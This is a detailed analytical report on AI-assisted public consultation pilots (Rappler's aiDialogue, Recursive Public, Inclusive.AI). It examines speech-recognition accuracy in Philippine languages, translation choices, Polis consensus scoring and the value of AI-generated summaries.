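Rappler concluded that human experts were needed to add nuance and detail to the ideas. Its January 2024 account doesn't describe a completed review or include an expert-edited version, so this last stage of the process remained largely a recommendation.

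The Collective Dialogues project combined AI with steps that people controlled, such as having experts curate AI-generated policy clauses or holding a final vote. OpenAI reported that the public still perceived this process as trustworthy and legitimate. This suggests that people don't necessarily object to AI drafting a policy if humans control the final text, but the participants were in the United States, so the result may not carry over to the Philippines.

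### What became of aiDialogue and Rai

Rappler continued to use aiDialogue after the OpenAI project. Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data and innovation, told DW Akademie that local governments had used it to consult their constituents and had then drawn up policies. Rappler also earned money from AI-powered market research. When the interviewer asked whether representative surveys were more reliable, Hapal replied that Rappler could complement surveys with qualitative information.

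The local consultations may be more important than the original pilot because a local government can adopt the policies it asks people about. If a town consults residents on a curfew and then changes it, they can see whether the change reflects their views and complain to the officials they elected. But Hapal didn't name the governments or describe the policies in the interview, so it is unclear how much the discussions influenced policy.

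Rappler later turned Rai into a news chatbot. The Global Investigative Journalism Network article *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* describes the focus group moderator as a low-risk start. In October 2024, Rappler introduced a much more ambitious version in its mobile app. It answers readers' questions using more than 400,000 published stories, as well as datasets that include candidates and results from five Philippine elections. Rappler wanted the chatbot to bring readers to the app when social media platforms were directing less attention to news.

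The new Rai searches a database of facts and the connections between them, and the language model writes an answer from the results. Rappler designed the system to add new stories every 15 minutes and to tell users when it lacks the information to answer. It still needs maintenance, and for several weeks one July a fault kept the latest stories out of its answers.

Rappler now uses the name Rai for a news chatbot that answers readers' questions. In 2023, Rai asked participants for their views. The news chatbot didn't simply replace aiDialogue, which Hapal described separately in the interview as a tool Rappler was still experimenting with.

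A version of Rai that could search Rappler's archive might be a better moderator. The archive could help it interpret a passing reference to a Philippine politician or scandal and generate a better follow-up question, supplying some of the subject knowledge that Ipsos considers important. It would also bring Rappler's choice of stories into the discussion. That might be useful in a consultation on flood control, but it would be harder to defend in one on media regulation, where Rappler has an interest in the outcome.

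## Working across languages

Language can change the result of a consultation through the question, the discussion, the transcript, the summary and the comparison between groups. A mistake at one stage usually carries through to the end, because whoever drafts a policy from a transcript hasn't heard the recording. Rappler had the most trouble with transcripts. Recursive Public and Inclusive.AI took most of their input in writing, so they didn't need speech recognition, but they still had to choose a language for their questions and statements.

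### Where mistakes get in

Even an accurate translation can change a question. Inclusive.AI's image prompt, "A nurse helping a CEO", does not specify the nurse's gender, which the researchers wanted people to discuss. A natural Hindi translation would specify it, because the verb form normally shows whether the nurse is a man or a woman. Bengali has no grammatical gender, so a Bengali version could leave the nurse's gender unspecified, as the English does. Participants reading the prompt in Hindi would then have answered a different question from those reading it in Bengali.

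Someone who isn't fluent in the language of a group discussion may say less than she intended, or make a simpler point. Even an accurate transcript won't reveal this, because it records only what she said. Transcription software can also replace, drop or add words, and a language model can misread a correct transcript.

Differences in wording can also distort comparisons between language groups. The Tagalog word *dapat* can mean "should" or "must". Suppose Tagalog speakers vote on whether companies *dapat* label AI images, while English speakers vote on whether companies "must" label them. Some English speakers may vote no because they don't want a legal requirement, which the Tagalog speakers may not have had in mind. Lower support among the English speakers could then be mistaken for a cultural difference.

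### Whisper in the Rappler sessions

In October 2023, Rappler wrote that Whisper models had trouble with recordings of "non-native English speakers", which could mean Filipinos speaking English. But in January 2024, Rappler named spoken Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon as the problem, and OpenAI also said the difficulty was with participants' own languages. Accented English was probably the smaller problem. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites research in which Whisper handled accents well, although its accuracy varied with the speaker's first language.

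Of the three languages, Whisper supports Tagalog but not Binisaya or Hiligaynon. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, of which 117,000 hours covered 96 languages. Binisaya is a common name for Cebuano, spoken in Cebu and much of the southern Philippines. Hiligaynon is the main language of Iloilo, where Rappler took aiDialogue on its roadshow.

Only the spoken sessions depended on Whisper, and they were meant partly for people who couldn't easily use the chat room. A Hiligaynon speaker at a meeting had to rely on it even though it didn't support her language. The errors therefore affected some of the people Rappler had tried hardest to include.

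Rappler's articles don't give an example of an altered view or count the errors, so the extent of the damage is unknown. Another test from the same year gives examples of such errors. In *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool*, Lim (2023) used Whisper to transcribe interviews from an American public broadcasting archive. The software sometimes wrote *kapatid* (sibling) where the speaker had said *kasama* (together), typically when the speaker had just been talking about siblings. It also turned some Tagalog speech into English, either by translating it or by writing down English words that sounded similar.

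In one interview, Whisper's transcript repeated "I was a farmer" for nearly 30 seconds. An archivist would spot the error immediately, but a language model used to find common themes in a consultation might treat the repetition as emphasis.

Many Filipinos switch between languages within a conversation, but Lim found that Whisper couldn't be set to more than one language per recording. Setting it to Tagalog reduced unwanted English translations, but when speakers used other Philippine languages, Whisper transcribed those as Tagalog too. Lim was one tester who spoke a Manila dialect of Tagalog and couldn't judge how accurately Whisper transcribed the other languages.

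### What an error rate measures

Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate. They compare the software's output with a correct transcript and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A perfect transcript scores 0%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

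The Tagalog sentence *Hindi dapat magsulat ng balita ang AI* means "AI should not write news". If the software misses *hindi*, the transcript reverses the speaker's view to "AI should write news", but the error rate is only 14%, or one error in seven words. If the software keeps *hindi* but splits *magsulat* into *mag sulat*, a kind of mistake Lim often saw, any Tagalog reader would still understand the sentence. Yet the error rate is twice as high, at 29%, because the split counts as one substitution and one insertion.

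In OpenAI's own tests, Whisper's large-v2 model had a word error rate of 13.8% in Tagalog, or about one error in seven words, compared with 4.2% in English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reports these results, which are based on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Smaller versions did much worse in Tagalog, with error rates of 27.7% for "small" and 65.6% for "tiny". Rappler doesn't say in its articles which version it used.

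Some of the gap between the Tagalog and English scores may reflect harmless differences in the transcripts. OpenAI's researchers standardized spelling, contractions and number formats in the English transcripts before scoring them. They did only basic cleaning in other languages because they lacked the linguistic knowledge to do more. A Tagalog transcript with "election" in place of *eleksyon* would count as wrong, even though the meaning is the same.

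But a prepared sentence read into a microphone is much easier to transcribe than a group discussion, where people interrupt each other and change languages. Even at an error rate of 13.8%, the transcript of a 10,000-word discussion would contain about 1,400 errors. Most might be trivial, but a reviewer would need the recording to find the ones that mattered.

### Philippine languages in 2025 and 2026

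*Fleurs-SLU* (2025) tested a newer model, Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI released in November 2023 as Rappler's consultations were ending. It used character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but counts letters and spaces instead of words. Splitting *magsulat* adds one space to a 37-character sentence, which gives a character error rate of about 3% but a word error rate of 29%. The newer model's 5.0% character error rate for Tagalog therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier 13.8% word error rate.

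| Language | Supported by Whisper | Word error rate, large-v2 | Character error rate, large-v3 | Translation of speech into English, large-v3 (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 4.2% | 3.1% | Not applicable |
| Tagalog | Yes | 13.8% | 5.0% | 21.2 |
| Cebuano (Binisaya) | No | Not tested | 17.4% | 6.2 |
| Hiligaynon | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A low score can mean that the software chose different but acceptable words, so it isn't a percentage of correct sentences. But 6.2 is very low, and the drop from Tagalog to Cebuano is far too large to be explained by acceptable differences in wording. Meta's rival model, SeamlessM4T v2, scored only 9.1 for Cebuano.

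Whisper transcribed much of the Cebuano speech but translated it poorly. A team consulting Cebuano speakers would therefore do better to produce a Cebuano transcript and have a person correct it before translating. The researchers also had to set Whisper to the closest supported language, and an organizer who doesn't know to do this may get worse results.

Recent work on other languages suggests how much harder ordinary recordings are to transcribe. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) reports word error rates mostly between 25% and 30%, without extra training, on videos in seven languages, including Hebrew, Mandarin and Japanese. If spontaneous Tagalog is similarly harder than read Tagalog, the 13.8% rate was optimistic for Rappler's groups.

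Speech recognition also still has trouble with people who mix languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared nine speech recognition setups for dictation. RT Whisper was the most accurate in languages other than English, but it lost one of the languages in 11% of two-language recordings. That figure can't be assumed to apply to Tagalog mixed with English, but the problem is a concern for any group that mixes languages. The study recommends distinguishing between speech that is missing and speech that is translated. This distinction would be useful in a consultation because an unwanted English translation may still preserve the participant's opinion.

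The same study found that Whisper-1, which had the lowest error rate in English, produced text for every clip that contained no speech. Engineers and researchers had already said in an Associated Press investigation, republished by Fortune (2024), that they had never seen another AI transcription tool invent as much text as Whisper. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce the problem. Whisper could turn a pause in a policy discussion into an opinion that nobody expressed.

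Tagalog transcription is now good enough for a first draft, but Cebuano needs much more correction. These tests have no result for Hiligaynon, so an organizer in Iloilo should run a trial before relying on the software.

### When the summary goes wrong

A language model can draw the wrong policy idea from a correct transcript. *FilBench* (2025) found that models confused Cebuano with Filipino, the national language, which is based on Tagalog. They usually did well with words that mean the same in both languages, such as *kwarta* (money), but tended to read *aso*, Cebuano for "smoke", as the Tagalog word for "dog". One model also seems to have mistaken *kawat*, Cebuano for "robbery", for the Tagalog word for "wire". If an artist in Cebu called AI training *kawat*, a model might summarize her complaint about theft as one about wire.

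*FilBench* tested translation and other tasks, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes would appear in a summary of a policy discussion. Newer models may also make fewer of them. The researchers suggest that the similarity between Tagalog and Cebuano lets a model apply what it has learned from Tagalog to Cebuano, but may also cause it to miss differences between them, particularly because it was trained on little Cebuano.

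Rappler traces policy ideas back to participants' comments, but this would catch a bad summary only if the person checking could read the original language. It wouldn't catch a bad transcript. If Whisper drops *hindi* ("not") from a comment that AI should not write news, and the model then proposes that AI should write news, an editor will find a matching comment in the transcript and approve the idea.

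Someone who speaks the language has to listen to the recording. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a review of research on newsroom tools, found that AI could save time, but that human review was still critical and the best systems made it easy. A consultation could make review easier by linking each policy idea to the few seconds of audio behind it. Rappler's first four human-moderated sessions, at 90 minutes each, would have produced six hours of recordings, which one or two people could have checked in full.

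### The languages of the other two pilots

Devine and colleagues don't say what language any of Recursive Public's three tracks used. They quote statements from the international and youth tracks in English without mentioning a translation, so both probably ran in English. The Taiwanese track probably used Mandarin, as vTaiwan's consultations normally do, but the report includes only an English summary of that track.

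The youth and Taiwanese cohorts answered the same question about human rights and local differences, but each wrote and voted on its own statements. At least 70% of votes went the same way on 43 of Taiwan's 75 statements and on only 2 of the youth cohort's 51. This doesn't necessarily mean that people in Taiwan agreed with each other more, because the young people may have written more divisive statements, and the Taiwanese cohort also had a meeting to discuss its views.

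The team would have needed some identical, carefully translated statements in both tracks to compare the cohorts properly. It wrote statements to start the conversations but doesn't report using the same ones in both tracks. The results can still be compared by topic. For example, both cohorts were divided over whether AI should adapt its answers to local conditions, though the votes can't show which cohort was more in favor.

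The team didn't test machine translation but lists it as future work. It describes holding consultations in different regions, each in a format suited to the local culture, and then combining the results. Translation would help connect these consultations, and people wouldn't all have to take part in the same one.

It is harder to tell which languages Inclusive.AI offered. Sharma and colleagues print the image prompt, voting options and questionnaire items in English, but an English-language article would do that even if participants had seen them in another language. English is the most likely choice, since the researchers ran the same experiment with people from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the United States.

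If the platform was only in English, the first round shows at most what some English-speaking AI users in those countries want from an image generator. That would fit the large share of graduates in the sample. Using only English could also make the countries look more alike than they are, because people who read and work in English are more likely to have followed American arguments about stereotypes in AI.

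Letting participants speak wouldn't have solved this in 2023. In OpenAI's tests, Whisper large-v2 had word error rates of 104.1% in Bengali and, in two major languages of Nigeria, 94.8% (Yoruba) and 88.9% (Hausa). It did better in Urdu and Hindi, at 22.6% and 21.5%. The problem appears to persist in India. *Global AI Speech Recognition Models Fail Indian Languages, Impacting Critical Services* (2026), an automated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes a national benchmark on which systems from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta performed poorly with Indian languages and dialects.

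### One translated conversation or several separate ones?

Organizers can include several languages by translating everything into one shared conversation. Everyone then reads and votes on the same statements, so the results are easy to compare if the translations are good. People can also respond to each other across languages, and a Hiligaynon speaker's objection can change the mind of someone in Manila or London who would never have attended a meeting in Iloilo.

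Translation errors affect small language groups most. If 480 people each wrote one statement in English and 20 people each wrote one in Hiligaynon, the Hiligaynon speakers would have to read 480 translated statements, while the English speakers would read only 20. Most participants would barely notice clumsy translations, but the Hiligaynon speakers would struggle with almost the entire discussion. If a mistranslation reverses a statement's meaning, people will vote on something its author never said, and correcting the translation afterward won't show how they would have voted on the original.

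The organizer could instead hold a separate conversation in each language and combine the summaries. Participants can then use their own expressions and local examples, and a moderator who speaks the language can ask what someone means by *dapat*. Much less text needs translating, so people can realistically check all the translations. Mixed speech is still a problem because a Tagalog group will use plenty of English.

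The main weakness of separate conversations is that the groups never hear each other. An hour and a half of argument in Cebuano may reach everyone else as five lines in English, without the reasons or the objections. Whoever combines the summaries also has to decide whether two groups are proposing the same thing. A language model could do this quickly, but it may confuse the languages with one another.

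It would be better to keep the conversations separate and follow them with a common vote. Each group would discuss the issue in its own language and check its own summary. The organizer would then choose perhaps 30 statements from all the groups and have people translate them for everyone to vote on. With four languages, that means 90 translations. A shared conversation with 500 statements would need 1,500, which few organizers could afford to have people check. This fits with Devine and colleagues' suggestion to have participants check summaries for accuracy and to compare communities' positions, "including in translation".

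This would take longer and require participants to come back, and choosing the 30 statements would give the organizer considerable influence. For spoken consultations in the Philippines, though, it seems clearly better than machine-translating everything. A shared conversation is easier to defend for short written statements in languages that translation software handles well, such as English and Mandarin. Recursive Public could have tried one with its youth and Taiwanese cohorts, who were already answering the same question.

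## Finding agreement with Polis in the Recursive Public pilot

Recursive Public's international cohort voted on 389 statements about the priorities for AI governance, too many to discuss in a meeting. The team used Polis to find the ones that people with different views could accept. Polis analyzes only the votes, not the statements' wording, so it avoids the trouble that Rappler's tools had with Tagalog and Cebuano, though participants still have to understand the statements.

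### How Polis groups people

The organizers write a question and some seed statements, which give the first participants something to vote on. A participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. She can add a statement of her own but can't reply to anyone else's. *Polis*, the developers' account of their method (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), says that leaving out reply threads makes it harder to take a conversation off topic.

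The Recursive Public team wrote seed statements to cover a range of views. It could also remove harmful or irrelevant statements, and it logged each decision. Devine and colleagues don't say how many of the 389 statements the team wrote. That number would be useful because early statements tend to collect more votes.

Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that most people vote on only a few statements, so much of the matrix is empty. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If eight people agreed and two disagreed, everyone who hasn't voted on it gets (8 − 2) / 10, or +0.6. Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes, who would otherwise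 clump together in the middle of the map.

Each remaining participant now has a row of 389 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each row to two. It finds the combination of statements on which participants' votes vary most, then a second combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. These become the two axes of a map, on which people who voted alike tend to be close together. The averages in the rows of people with few votes pull them toward the center, so Polis moves them back outward. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the center as the raw calculation would place them.

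The map leaves out much of the variation in votes. In vTaiwan's Uber consultation, which had 1,238 participants and 98 statements after cleaning, the first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22% of the variation, and the second captured 6.2%. The map therefore left out about 72%, so two people shown close together could have disagreed about many statements. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) also warns that PCA isn't designed for binary data like agree-or-disagree votes.

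Polis then divides the people on the map into groups with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm places a chosen number of centers on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with difference between them.

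*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, notes that Polis starts at two when it searches for the number of opinion groups, so it can't conclude that everybody belongs in one. People who agree on almost everything will still normally appear as two or more groups. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Group* that there is no one right way to detect such groups.

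### Scoring agreement across the groups

A large group can give a statement a high overall percentage even if a smaller group hates it. Polis therefore has a measure called group-informed consensus, which starts by estimating how likely a member of each group is to agree:

Estimated agreement in a group = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

"Votes" includes disagreements and passes. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 keep the estimate sensible when there are few votes. If one member of a group has voted and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1, and a group with no votes gets 1/2.

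Here is how the formula treats three statements, assuming that everyone votes.

| Statement | Agrees in group 1 | Agrees in group 2 | Overall support | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 8/12 × 8/12 = 0.44 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 11/12 × 5/12 = 0.38 |
| C | 100 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 91% | 101/102 × 1/12 = 0.08 |

A and B are equally popular overall, but A scores higher because both groups like it. C has by far the most support but the worst score, because all ten people in the small group reject it. The developers designed the formula this way to guard against the tyranny of the majority.

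The scores are only useful for ranking statements within one conversation. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two large groups and 0.17 if there are five. The score also depends on where k-means draws the group boundaries. A statement with the same 14 supporters could get either A's score or B's, depending on how the algorithm divided the 20 people.

When groups differ in size, the formula can also score a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that most of both groups support. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, imagine groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement with 60 supporters. If 60% of each group supports it, multiplying the two shares gives 0.36. If the supporters are instead 30 people from each group, the shares are 43% and 100%, and the result is 0.43. Blair and colleagues propose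 dropping the single division into groups. To score a statement, they would take every other statement in turn, check how far its supporters and its opponents both accept the one being scored, and average the results. In their experiments, this was considerably less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method.

The biggest weakness of Polis for an international consultation may be that its groups needn't correspond to countries. If participants from outside Britain were spread across all the groups, a statement could score well even if most of those participants rejected it. Remesh, a similar platform, usually uses groups that the organizers define in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its approval in the least favorable group. The Recursive Public team could have compared British participants with everyone else in the same way, provided it had linked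 people's background answers to their votes.

### What the agenda-setting vote found

Participants reached firm consensus on 307 (79%) of the 389 statements in the agenda-setting exercise, with at least 70% of votes going the same way. On 171 statements (44%), at least 90% of votes went the same way. One of the most popular statements was "We need to educate about the potential benefits and limitations/biases of generative AI", with 77 votes for and 3 against. Another, with 83 votes for and 4 against, called for global AI regulation to involve civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community.

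These counts are based on overall percentages, so statements A, B and C would all have qualified as firm consensus, and C would have been among the 171. The counts also include statements on which the consensus was to disagree.

Both popular statements are easy to vote for because neither requires anyone to give anything up. An AI company and a group campaigning against it could both support a process that involves industry and civil society, but still disagree about who makes the final decision. Similarly, both sides in the Uber consultation wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may break down on narrower decisions, as it did in the youth cohort.

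The question was also a poor match for the tool. The team wanted to know what should be at the top of the agenda, which requires ranking, but a Polis participant can agree with all 389 statements without ever choosing between two of them. Small and colleagues had written in 2021 that Polis tends to do less well with questions about priorities. They considered All Our Ideas, which asks people to choose between pairs of statements, better at producing a ranking. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that an opinion with very high approval may be one everybody takes for granted, and so not what the debate is about.

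Statements also receive different numbers of votes, because Polis gives priority to those that are new, win agreement or help to place people on the map. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes gets about 20 times the priority of one with 15. This helps new statements get noticed, but one that the first few voters dislike may never collect many more votes.

With so few votes, agreement can be luck. If people are evenly split on a statement and five of them vote, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four will vote the same way, which is enough for firm consensus. With 80 voters, the chance of reaching 70% by luck is less than one in a thousand.

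When the team mapped the results, it kept only the 250 statements with more than five votes and at least 75% of votes going the same way. This test was stricter than the one for firm consensus, which 307 statements had passed. It's unclear how many of the 57 excluded statements had too few votes and how many had majorities between 70% and 75%. A minimum of six votes is still low. If opinion is evenly split, at least five out of six voters will vote the same way 22% of the time.

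The published vote counts also leave out passes. The statement on who should be involved in regulation had 95% support among people who agreed or disagreed with it. If another 40 people had passed, its support among everyone who voted on it would have been 65%. The 307 statements may also contain fewer than 307 distinct ideas. Small and colleagues found that people become more likely to submit near-duplicates as a conversation grows, so five versions of a popular demand for transparency could add five to the total unless a moderator removed four.

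The exercise was more useful for showing which issues people would raise if OpenAI didn't choose the subject. OpenAI had limited its grant program to model behavior, but participants voted 68 to 5 for AI governance to consider energy demands and physical infrastructure. They also worried about AI concentrating power in companies or governments. Changing ChatGPT's answers wouldn't resolve either issue, and a survey limited to OpenAI's questions might have missed both.

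### Grouping ideas by meaning

Polis is most informative when people fall into distinct camps, as they did over Uber. Devine and colleagues write that their open-ended question produced a less distinctive map. So they added Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that groups ideas instead of people.

Talk to the City first uses a language model to extract the main arguments from participants' statements. It then converts each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Clustering algorithms group arguments with similar embeddings into topics, and a language model writes a label and summary for each topic.

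Suppose one person writes that AI should use less electricity, and another that data centers must save power. Talk to the City would probably group the two statements even if nobody had voted on them. Polis would group the two authors only if they voted in similar ways, perhaps on subjects unrelated to energy. Someone choosing topics for a meeting needs statements grouped by subject, while finding a compromise between rival camps requires grouping people by how they vote.

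The team's final map had nine topics. Talk to the City had proposed labeling two of them "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation", which did little to show how they differed. Analysts looked at the language that set the two topics apart and renamed them "Conservationism", which covers AI's own use of energy and hardware, and "Techno-environmentalism", which covers using AI to help the environment. The new labels are still a little confusing, because the statements on poaching and logging belong to "Techno-environmentalism". Devine and colleagues accept that other analysts could reasonably have described the topics differently.

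Participants mostly agreed about digital rights, the power of AI companies and governments, and AI's environmental harms. The team found more division over geopolitics, international governance, and democratization and security. Even the mapped statements on these topics had wide agreement, because the map included only statements on which at least 75% of votes went the same way. On international governance, for example, there was consensus against a world government or a global AI agency and in favor of a permanent forum on regulation. These topics probably counted as divisive because fewer of their statements reached 90% agreement.

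Calling "democratization and security" divisive was also awkward, because Devine and colleagues thought it probably combined two topics, one on who controls AI and the other on dangers such as hacking and manipulation. A policymaker can't tell from the label which topic people disagreed about. Someone deciding where to consult further would want to start with the statements that split participants most evenly, which were among the 139 that the team had left off the map.

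The size of a topic doesn't show how popular it is, either, because a few keen people can write a lot of statements. The AI Objectives Institute says Talk to the City isn't meant for "validated preference aggregation." The team still needed the Polis votes to learn how many people agreed.

The pilot also tested using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarize the youth cohort's discussion. Devine and colleagues report strong alignment between this summary and the analysts' own, but the vote counts in Claude's summary are inconsistent. Claude sorted 54 statements into three themes and gave each theme's total agree and disagree votes, which sum to 925. Yet four statements in the same summary had 919 votes in total. That would leave six votes for the other 50, although 54 statements had received at least ten votes each.

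The totals must therefore either be wrong or measure something other than all the votes on each theme's statements, though a reader would naturally take them for vote totals. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) had warned that limits on how much text a model could handle at once made summaries of Polis data worse. Whatever caused the problem here, adding up the votes with ordinary software would have avoided it, and the model could still have described the themes.

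OpenAI reported that participants in the pilot's roundtables were interested in what AI could do for democratic processes, but cautious about how much influence democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

### The meeting in Taiwan

In Taiwan, the online vote led to a face-to-face discussion. vTaiwan usually identifies stakeholders and prepares background material before opening a Polis consultation, then brings people together to discuss the results. Peter Cui, a vTaiwan contributor, writes in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation article *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance* that the community used Polis to pick the most divisive topics for the meeting. Devine and colleagues' main summaries of the agenda-setting exercise focused instead on agreement.

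About 40 people attended. Cui writes that the discussions included engineers, legislators, gender groups and Indigenous communities. He also writes that preparing them was difficult. Many stakeholders needed an introduction to AI, but starting with experts could put other people off. The topics were also hard to separate, and a discussion of bias soon turned into one about training data and then privacy.

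The organizers arranged the meeting around three subjects. On data and privacy, most participants agreed that the rules needed updating for AI but argued about the limits of data use. On bias, most agreed that AI companies shouldn't decide whether an answer is biased or discriminatory, but couldn't agree on who should have the final say. The third subject was whether AI should adapt to local conditions, which the youth cohort had also discussed.

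These results are more useful than another large majority in favor of transparency because they show where agreement stops. Someone drafting a policy would know that a company's internal bias review wouldn't satisfy this group and that they would next need to choose an alternative. Cui also reports that participants found Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act insufficient for dealing with AI, so legislators at least know which law to look at.

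*Computing consensus* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, argues that Polis's developers have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds. This fairly describes the agenda-setting exercise, in which participants couldn't reply to each other and Polis found statements they already agreed with or would agree with on sight. At the meeting, people could explain their objections and change a proposal until more of them accepted it. But only forty people took part, and those with the time and confidence to attend may have had different views from people who only voted.

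Devine and colleagues don't say whether the 36 participants who added their opinions online after the meeting had attended it. The team saw a "narrowing down of key points for discussion", but they don't publish votes from before and after, so readers can't tell whether the meeting changed anyone's mind.

vTaiwan has kept the format. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a later consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted on Polis by December 17, 2024, and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei three days later. Polis identified five opinion groups, and moderators invited people from different groups to explain their reasons. The researchers also used a consensus index, the share of responses that match the majority opinion, as part of their effort to assess how discussion affects people's views. The 2023 pilot lacked a measure of this kind.

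### How much of the recursion took place

The Taiwanese meeting left open who should decide whether an AI system's answer is biased. Because each discussion in a recursive process feeds the next, an international group could vote on several bodies that might decide this and send its answer back to Taiwan. *Collective intelligence and AI governance* (Luciano, 2023) reports that Flynn Devine argued at a webinar for participation that has to "move at the same pace as technology and societal norms".

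In its grant proposal, the team planned a continuous discussion with two "snapshots" of opinion, on October 6 and November 24, 2023. The team would publish each snapshot and feed it back into the discussion so that participants could refine or change their views.

The pilot carried out only part of this process. The agenda-setting exercise was supposed to identify contentious subjects for a "deep dive", a second deliberation on one narrow question. But the team had already put the question it used, on human rights and local differences, in its grant proposal before any participant voted. The question also doesn't match any of the topics the team later called divisive. The international cohort's votes may have influenced the decision to keep the question, but Devine and colleagues don't describe any such influence.

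The participants changed as well as the subject. The published agenda came from the international cohort, and the published deep-dive results came from the youth and Taiwanese cohorts. Devine and colleagues don't report that either of these two cohorts began with the international group's conclusions.

The link between online input and the meeting was most complete in Taiwan, where online votes shaped the meeting and more people then contributed online. Elsewhere, analysts summarized the youth discussion and returned the summary to participants. The team lists returning results to all the communities as the last step of its process, but it doesn't report a new vote on those results. Without one, the team couldn't measure whether participants accepted the analysts' conclusions or had changed their minds.

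Devine and colleagues say they needed more time to truly test how one process can feed into another, and they leave automatic links between deliberations for future work. A speaker from the AI Objectives Institute later confirmed, in a transcript published by SayIt, that the institute hadn't yet built Talk to the City into a tool with a "recursive loop".

Automation would make it more important to check the summaries. Claude's vote totals don't match the votes, so if the next group had started from them, its conclusions could have carried the mistake into a third discussion. A person can catch this kind of error fairly easily after one round, but it becomes much harder once several communities have built on it.

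The team could have tested a simple version by hand. The youth deliberation took two days and the planned snapshots were seven weeks apart, which would have left time to ask the international cohort the Taiwanese group's unresolved question about bias and send the answer back to Taipei for another vote.

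## Local politics, law and culture in the questions and answers

Recursive Public's international cohort readily agreed that AI regulation should reflect diverse moral traditions. The youth cohort had to answer a harder question about what an AI system should do when a local law or tradition conflicts with human rights.

### Should the answer depend on the country?

This combined two questions: what principles should guide AI on subjects such as women's and LGBTQ rights, and whether its answers should change with the "location or culture" in which people use it. mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) lists them separately, which would make them easier to answer. Someone can believe that AI should always respect human rights and still want it to give different legal information in Manila and Madrid.

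The phrase "location or culture" also combines two things that often differ. A Filipino nurse working in Riyadh lives under Saudi law but may share few Saudi customs. A model that adapted its answers to her location would treat her like any other user in the city. To adapt to her culture instead, it would have to ask where she was from or guess.

Devine and colleagues worked with experts to prepare learning material for this discussion. They published the youth cohort's votes on four statements, paraphrased here.

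| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country doesn't respect human rights | 74 | 195 | 27.5% |
| In very religious countries, tools like ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in their answers | 144 | 106 | 57.6% |
| ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should differ by country | 55 | 207 | 21.0% |
| AI should not make decisions where there is an ethical dilemma | 102 | 36 | 73.9% |

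The percentages leave out passes, which the team didn't publish.

A majority wanted AI to reflect religious traditions, but much larger majorities opposed having it follow abusive laws or vary its answers on women's rights. Of the 327 participants, 106 opposed reflecting traditions and another 77 passed or didn't vote on that statement. Even if all 183 of them were among the 207 who opposed varying the answers on women's rights, the other 24 must have supported reflecting traditions, and the actual overlap was probably much larger.

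These participants may have been distinguishing customs from rights. A chatbot can plan someone's workday around prayer times or leave pork off a wedding menu without restricting anyone's freedom. But if it tells a woman that she shouldn't travel without her husband's permission, it supports a restriction on hers.

The wording may also explain part of the difference, because only the statement about laws mentioned a conflict with human rights. Support for reflecting tradition would probably have fallen if the statement had added "even if those traditions deny women equal rights". Many people who rejected the statement about laws would presumably want ChatGPT to obey a country's privacy law. The team could have tested this by including each statement with and without the conflict.

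The statement on women's rights covers both factual and moral questions. Whether a woman can get a divorce without her husband's consent depends on where she lives, but a participant might reasonably want a model to give the same answer everywhere about whether she should need it. The 207 people who disagreed were probably thinking of the moral question. A developer who took their vote literally could make a model worse at giving legal information.

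Some cases involve both custom and rights. Suppose a young man in a very religious country asks how to tell his parents that he is gay. A model could reflect local tradition by warning him how his family might react, which could keep him safe, or by telling him that he is doing something wrong. The 57.6% majority doesn't show which of these two answers people would accept. None of the four published statements mentions LGBTQ rights, even though the question put to participants did.

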